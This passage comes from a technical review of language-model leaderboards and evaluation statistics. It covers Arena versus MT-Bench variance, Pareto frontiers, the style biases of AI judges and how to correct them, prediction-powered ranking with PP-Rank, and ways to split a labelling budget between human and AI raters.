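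The paper's argument for curated benchmarks is less convincing. Lee says that differences between models are easier to detect on MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of prompts, than on Chatbot Arena, because results vary less from prompt to prompt. For models tested on both, the variance between prompts was about 1.5 times higher on Arena. But the typical margin between two models was slightly smaller on MT-Bench, though the two benchmarks did not compare all the same pairs.

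Variation between prompts also does not change the number of votes needed if every vote uses a new random prompt. In the code and poetry example, each such vote has a 55% chance of going to A, just as it would if A had a 55% chance on every prompt. The variation matters when many votes share a few prompts. With 1,000 votes on ten random prompts, the standard error would be 8 points instead of 1.6, because the ten might by chance include seven about code.

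### Keeping the criteria separate

Another option is to give up on a single ranking. The method of Shan and colleagues, mentioned earlier, finds the strict Pareto frontier, which contains every model that no other model beats on all the criteria. Suppose four models have these scores:

| Model | Code | Poetry | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Q | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| R | 1 | 1 | Yes |
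| S | 0.5 | 0.5 | No, R is better at both |

The model with the best weighted average on code and poetry is on the frontier whatever weights a user picks, so nobody has to set them before collecting votes. But some models on the frontier, such as R, never have the best average, because either P or Q has a higher one under any weights. R would still suit someone who needs a model that is not terrible at either task.

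The sampling works much like the active ranking algorithm of Heckel and colleagues, but each vote is about one criterion, and every model has a separate average win rate for each criterion. The method collects votes in phases, and each phase roughly quadruples the total number of votes for every undecided model and criterion. When Shan and colleagues applied the method to Arena votes on code, mathematics and following instructions, three models were on the frontier.

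Each extra criterion needs its own votes and usually adds models to the frontier. If 20 models had unrelated scores on different criteria, the frontier would contain 3.6 models on average with two criteria and 7.3 with three. Real models that are good at one task tend to be good at others, which keeps the frontier smaller, but with enough criteria it would include almost every model.

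## Using AI judges to save human votes

An AI judge is a language model that picks the better of two answers or predicts which one people would prefer. Each of its verdicts costs a fraction of what a human vote costs, and it can compare every pair of models on every prompt. Researchers can use these verdicts in place of human votes, correct their errors with a smaller number of human votes, or use them to choose which comparisons people should judge.

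### Replacing the human vote

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed AI judges because human preferences are slow and expensive to collect. *Arena-Lite* and the Swiss tournaments described earlier replace all human votes with AI judgments.

But AI judges often disagree with people. In an arena-style test from *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human preferences. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable because people also disagree with each other. Averaging over many votes reduces random errors but not an AI judge's systematic preferences.

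Suppose model P writes plain answers and model Q writes elaborate ones. P has a score of 1.0 and Q has 0.5, so people prefer P 62% of the time. An AI judge rates quality as well as people do but adds 1.0 for elaboration, so it scores Q at 1.5 and prefers Q 62% of the time. After 100 of its votes, the 95% interval for Q's win rate runs from about 52% to 72%. After 10,000, the interval narrows to 61% to 63%, but Q is still wrongly ranked above P.

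Real judges have preferences like this. In a test from *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini always chose the more elaborate of two answers with equal content. Showing each pair in both orders removes a preference for the first or second answer, but that preference is often a minor problem. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured style biases of 0.10 to 0.76 across five judges, compared with position biases of at most 0.04. Three of the judges preferred longer answers, Claude preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was roughly neutral, so changing the judge could change which models benefit.

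Combining several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Xu and colleagues ranked 45 language models without human votes and estimated each judge's reliability along with the models' scores. But if most judges favor elaborate answers, a judge that does not will look unreliable, as voters with unusual taste do in Crowd-BT.

### Modelling the judge's bias

An obvious remedy is to include the bias in the Bradley-Terry model. Xu, Zeng and colleagues write the chance that a judge prefers the first answer, i, to the second, j, as

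$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j+c(x_i-x_j)+\kappa)}}$$

where x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a plain one, c is the bonus for elaboration and κ is the bonus for being shown first.

The judge's votes can determine κ if the judge sees pairs in both orders, but not c. In the example, the judge treats Q as if it scored 1.5. This could be a quality of 0.5 plus a bonus of 1.0, or a quality of 1.5 with no bonus. Both predict the same votes. The fit can separate quality from bias only because its prior assumes that elaborate answers are no better than plain ones on average.

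The model was tested on answers made from true and false statements, with elaboration added at random, so the assumption was correct. Each judge compared 30 answers, and the aim was to find the best five. The table gives the share of the true top five that was found using all the comparisons.

| Judge | Ordinary model | Model with bias |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 64% | 86% |
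| GPT-4o mini | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 100% |

Five cheap judges gained 20 to 32 percentage points, though only Llama and Qwen had enough tests for the gain to be statistically significant. The strongest judges found the top five without correction, so the method mainly makes cheap judges more useful. A simpler method that removed the effect of length after fitting the scores did equally well when all the comparisons were available.

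The correction does harm when length is a sign of quality. In SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tended to be better, and the correction reduced the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%.

One solution is to write the same content in a plain and an elaborate version. The two have the same quality by construction, so the judge's preference between them measures c directly. Another is to collect some trusted comparisons, from people or a strong judge, and use the correction only if the corrected model agrees with them at least as well as the ordinary model does. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this check never passed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials for each sample size. But even with 40 comparisons, it passed only 59% of the useful corrections.

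The method also chooses which pairs the judge compares. It picks the pair with the highest value of

$$p(1-p)\,s^2\,\big(H(q_i)+H(q_j)\big)$$

where p is the predicted chance that the judge picks i, s is the standard deviation of the gap, and $q_i$ is the probability that item i is in the top k. The first two factors are twice the approximate information gain given earlier. The entropy H is 1 bit for an item with a 50% chance of being in the top k and 0.29 bits for one with a 95% chance, so the method concentrates on the boundary of the shortlist.

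With Llama as the judge and 120 comparisons, this rule found 82% of the top five, compared with 61% when the comparisons were spread evenly. With the ordinary model, it found 51%, compared with 50%. Choosing pairs well helps little if the scores are converging on the wrong ranking. The rule also beat Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses pairs by drawing random scores from the posterior, but only when the judge always gave the same verdict on a pair. When verdicts could vary, neither method was clearly better.

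### Correcting predictions with human votes

Prediction-powered estimation uses human votes to measure the AI judge's error instead of assuming it. Suppose the judge compares models A and B on 10,000 prompts that have no human votes. On another 400 prompts, both the judge and people vote.

1. The judge prefers A on 62% of the 10,000 prompts.
2. On the 400 prompts, people prefer A 54% of the time and the judge 61% of the time, so the average human-minus-judge difference is -7 points.
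3. Adding this difference to 62% gives an estimate of 55%.

The human votes alone would give 54%. The estimate is one percentage point higher because the judge's verdicts suggest that the 400 prompts suited A slightly less well than the larger set.

The correction removes the judge's bias on average, provided the two sets of prompts come from the same source. But a poor judge can make the estimate less precise, because its random errors add noise to the differences. The usual solution is to multiply the judge's contribution by a weight λ:

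$$\text{estimate} = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average human vote, and the other two terms are the judge's averages on the large set and on the prompts that people also judged. Setting λ to 1 gives the calculation above, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge out. The table shows how many human votes would be needed without the judge to match the 400 used with it in this example.

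| Judge's agreement with people | Worth with λ = 1 | Best λ | Worth with best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% (chance) | 200 votes | 0 | 400 votes |
| 68% | 310 votes | 0.35 | 450 votes |
| 80% | 490 votes | 0.59 | 610 votes |
| 90% | 950 votes | 0.79 | 1,060 votes |

At GPT-5.2's level of agreement, trusting the judge fully would be worse than ignoring it, and even the best λ adds only the equivalent of about 50 votes. A judge that gives well-calibrated probabilities instead of win-or-lose verdicts could do better.

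Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is evaluating, correction methods of this kind can at most halve the number of true labels needed. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. The limit matters most for the newest models, since there may be no stronger model to judge them.

### Prediction-powered ranking with active sampling

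PP-Rank, the method of Sargent and colleagues, extends the calculation to a whole leaderboard whose sampling policy depends on earlier votes. In effect, it estimates the win rate of model i against model j as

$$\hat w_{ij} = \lambda \bar f_{ij} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\text{votes on } i,j} \frac{y-\lambda f}{\pi}$$

where $\bar f_{ij}$ is the judge's average prediction on the unlabelled prompts, y is a human vote, f is the judge's prediction for the same prompt, π is the probability that the site showed the pair, and T is the total number of votes on all pairs. It then fits Bradley-Terry scores to these win rates, counting every pair equally. Dividing by π is the inverse propensity weighting described earlier.

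A good judge is especially helpful for rare pairs, whose votes have large weights. Suppose i beats j 60% of the time overall, but the judge gives i a 90% chance on a particular prompt. If i wins, the vote differs from the judge's prediction by only 0.1, compared with 0.4 from the overall win rate, so the weight magnifies less noise. If i loses, the difference is larger with the judge (0.9 instead of 0.6), but losses are uncommon on such prompts if the judge is right.

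PP-Rank estimates λ from the votes and can use a different value for each pair. Sargent and colleagues prove that, in large samples, using the judge with the best λ never increases the total variance of the scores. In their simulations, the average λ approached 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one.

They tested PP-Rank in the simulated arena of ten models described earlier. Ten AI judges rated answers to the 10,000 prompts with votes and to 30,000 more without votes, and their ratings were averaged. Both columns use inverse propensity weighting.

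| Measure | Votes alone | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the scores | 0.0112 | 0.0072 |
| Average width of the confidence intervals | 0.341 | 0.276 |
| Average width of the rank sets | 2.07 | 1.87 |
| Trials with the exact order | 29% | 36% |
| Trials that certified the best model | 52% | 74% |

The squared error fell by 36% and the intervals were 19% narrower. A method using only human votes would need about 15,600 of them to match the squared error that PP-Rank reached with 10,000. The last row comes from the certification test described earlier.

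PP-Rank needs both the human correction and the weighting. In the four-policy test described earlier, its worst interval had 87% or 88% coverage under every policy, close to the intended 90%. The worst interval from the judge alone never contained the true value. The worst interval from a standard prediction-powered method without the weights had 17% coverage or less under the three policies that sampled unevenly.

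The gains may be smaller with real voters, because Sargent and colleagues simulated the human votes with a reward model, which is more consistent than a person and so easier to predict. The reward model may also share biases with the AI judges. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, apparently the same reward model, was highly susceptible to several of the biases it tested. If the reward model and the judge both favor the same style, the test will overstate how well the judge predicts human votes.

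### Why human votes are still needed

People disagree, so no AI judge can predict every individual vote correctly. If one could, PP-Rank could rank the models from its predictions alone. Sargent and colleagues prove that when votes are noisy, the earlier limit on pairs whose chance of being shown shrinks to zero still applies, even with an AI judge. A site has to keep collecting human votes on a pair to find out how far the judge is wrong about it.

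A good judge lets a site show expensive or unpopular pairs less often. PP-Rank can lower each pair's minimum chance of being shown until a cautious estimate of its variance matches the variance from human votes alone. Sargent and colleagues tested this in a separate simulation with four models that cost $40, $3, $0.16 and $0.07 per million tokens. The sampling policy favoured the two cheapest models, so most of the cost came from the occasional battles with the $40 model.

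| Judge | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 52.6% |
| Three-quarters perfect, one-quarter uninformative | 40.7% |
| Half and half | 14.3% |
| One-quarter perfect, three-quarters uninformative | 2.0% |
| Uninformative | 0.2% |

A perfect judge gives the true probability of each result, not the result itself. Score errors were about the same as with human votes alone, or slightly smaller. The savings come from running expensive models less often, and they depend heavily on the large differences in price. Both methods used the same 5,000 simulated votes.

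### Dividing a budget between judges and people

PP-Rank takes the number of human votes as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, ask how many to buy when a cheap rater can judge every prompt and a costly one only some. Let r be the cost of a cheap rating divided by that of a costly one, V the variance of the costly ratings, and E the cheap rater's mean squared error in predicting them. The best share of prompts to send to the costly rater is

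$$\sqrt{r\,\frac{E}{V-E}}$$

unless E is at least V/(1+r), in which case the cheap rater is not worth using.

Suppose a human vote costs $1, an AI prediction costs 2 cents, and two models are evenly matched, so V is 0.25. If the judge's predictions have a squared error of 0.15, the best share of prompts to send to people under the formula is 17%. With $100, the researcher can get AI predictions for about 518 prompts and human votes on 90 of them, for a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. Spending the whole $100 on human votes would give a standard error of 5 points. If the squared error were 0.20, the best share would rise to 28% and the standard error would be 4.8 points, only slightly better than with human votes alone.

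If the judge is more reliable on some prompts than others, the best policy is to request human votes more often on the prompts where it is less reliable. The chance of asking for a human vote should be proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that prompt, and above a certain error the researcher should always ask. A prompt with an expected squared error of 0.16 should be twice as likely to get a human vote as one with 0.04, if neither reaches the cutoff. Inverse propensity weighting again keeps the extra votes on difficult prompts from distorting the average.

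On Chatbot Arena prompts, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. Their active policy reduced the error to 5 percentage points with about 40% of the budget needed when using only costly ratings. But the costly rater was another AI model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small model trained to imitate it. Imitating Gemini is probably easier than predicting human votes. The policy's settings also came from comparisons of other models. When the researchers instead chose the settings from the first 200 costly ratings, the gains were smaller.

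They did use human labels in a test of whether a system's answers were correct and supported by the cited source. Sending a fixed share of prompts to people and choosing prompts actively both improved the estimate, but active choice was only slightly better because the judge estimated its own uncertainty poorly. The fixed share is therefore a sensible default, at least until tests show that the judge's uncertainty estimates predict its errors.

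Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found that an even simpler method gives most of the benefit. It sorts the comparisons into ten bins by the judge's score, asks people to judge the same share of each bin and averages their votes. In eight tests on human preferences, this reduced the mean squared error by between 7% and 38% compared with not using the bins. Adding the best possible linear correction of the kind described above reduced the error by only another 1% to 5% on these tests and 19 others. The method requires a fixed set of comparisons, and a live arena cannot sort its users' prompts before they arrive.

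Sending more human votes to the bins where the judge was uncertain was riskier. For 19 question-answering systems, its effect on squared error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain that the answers in its top bin were supported by their sources, but people agreed for only 77% of them. This method had cut the human labels in that bin from 25 to 5.

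### Choosing which pairs people judge

An AI judge can also help without contributing votes to the final scores. *CropReward* (2026), a benchmark of ways to crop photographs, had 106,995 pairs to label. Five AI models voted on each pair, and their agreement determined how many people judged it. The people never saw the AI votes, and another person reviewed any pair they disagreed on. All the final labels came from people, so an overconfident AI judge could leave a difficult pair with too few human votes but could not decide its label.

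Park, Chung and Jang (2026), in *Surprise-Guided MergeSort*, go further and let some pairs skip human judgement. Their method uses a vision-language model, an AI model that can read both images and text, to schedule the human comparisons:

1. Ask people and the AI model about the same 100 random pairs. If they agree on fewer than 70%, give up on sorting and compare items with similar Elo ratings.
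2. Have the AI model score every item, and use the scores as the starting order.
3. Run Mergesort, which repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones, to find pairs whose order matters for the next merge.
4. Calculate a surprise score for each pair, and send the 100 most surprising pairs to people.
5. Settle many of the other pairs using the Elo ratings or the current order, then continue merging. If A beat B and B beat C in human votes, assume that A beats C.

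The surprise score runs from 0 to 1. It gives a weight of 0.4 to the AI model's uncertainty after seeing the pair in both orders, 0.3 to how close the Elo ratings are, and 0.3 to how much five AI ratings disagree. If the AI model gives one image a 55% chance of beating another, their Elo ratings are 100 points apart, and the five AI ratings split 3 to 2, the score is 0.87, so the pair would probably go to people. With an 80% chance, a gap of 300 points, and unanimous AI ratings, the score would be 0.25.

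Park and colleagues tested the method on three sets of images and three of text, with at most 600 simulated human votes on each. Its average Kendall coefficient was 0.711, compared with 0.668 for choosing pairs at random and 0.641 for choosing pairs with similar Elo ratings. The best competing method, which chose pairs using the electrical resistance of the comparison graph, averaged 0.681 but did better than Park's method on two of the text sets. On most of the datasets, Park's method settled more than 500 pairs without asking people.

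This is weak evidence for the scheduling itself. Each result comes from a single run, and on one set of images, two runs of the similar-Elo method with apparently the same 600 votes scored 0.593 and 0.648, so differences of a few points could be chance. The researchers did not test the surprise score separately, so the gain may come mostly from the AI model's starting order. They also did not report how many of the automatically settled pairs were right. As with Quicksort, a wrong vote can put items that nobody compared in the wrong order, and this method may never ask people about those items again.
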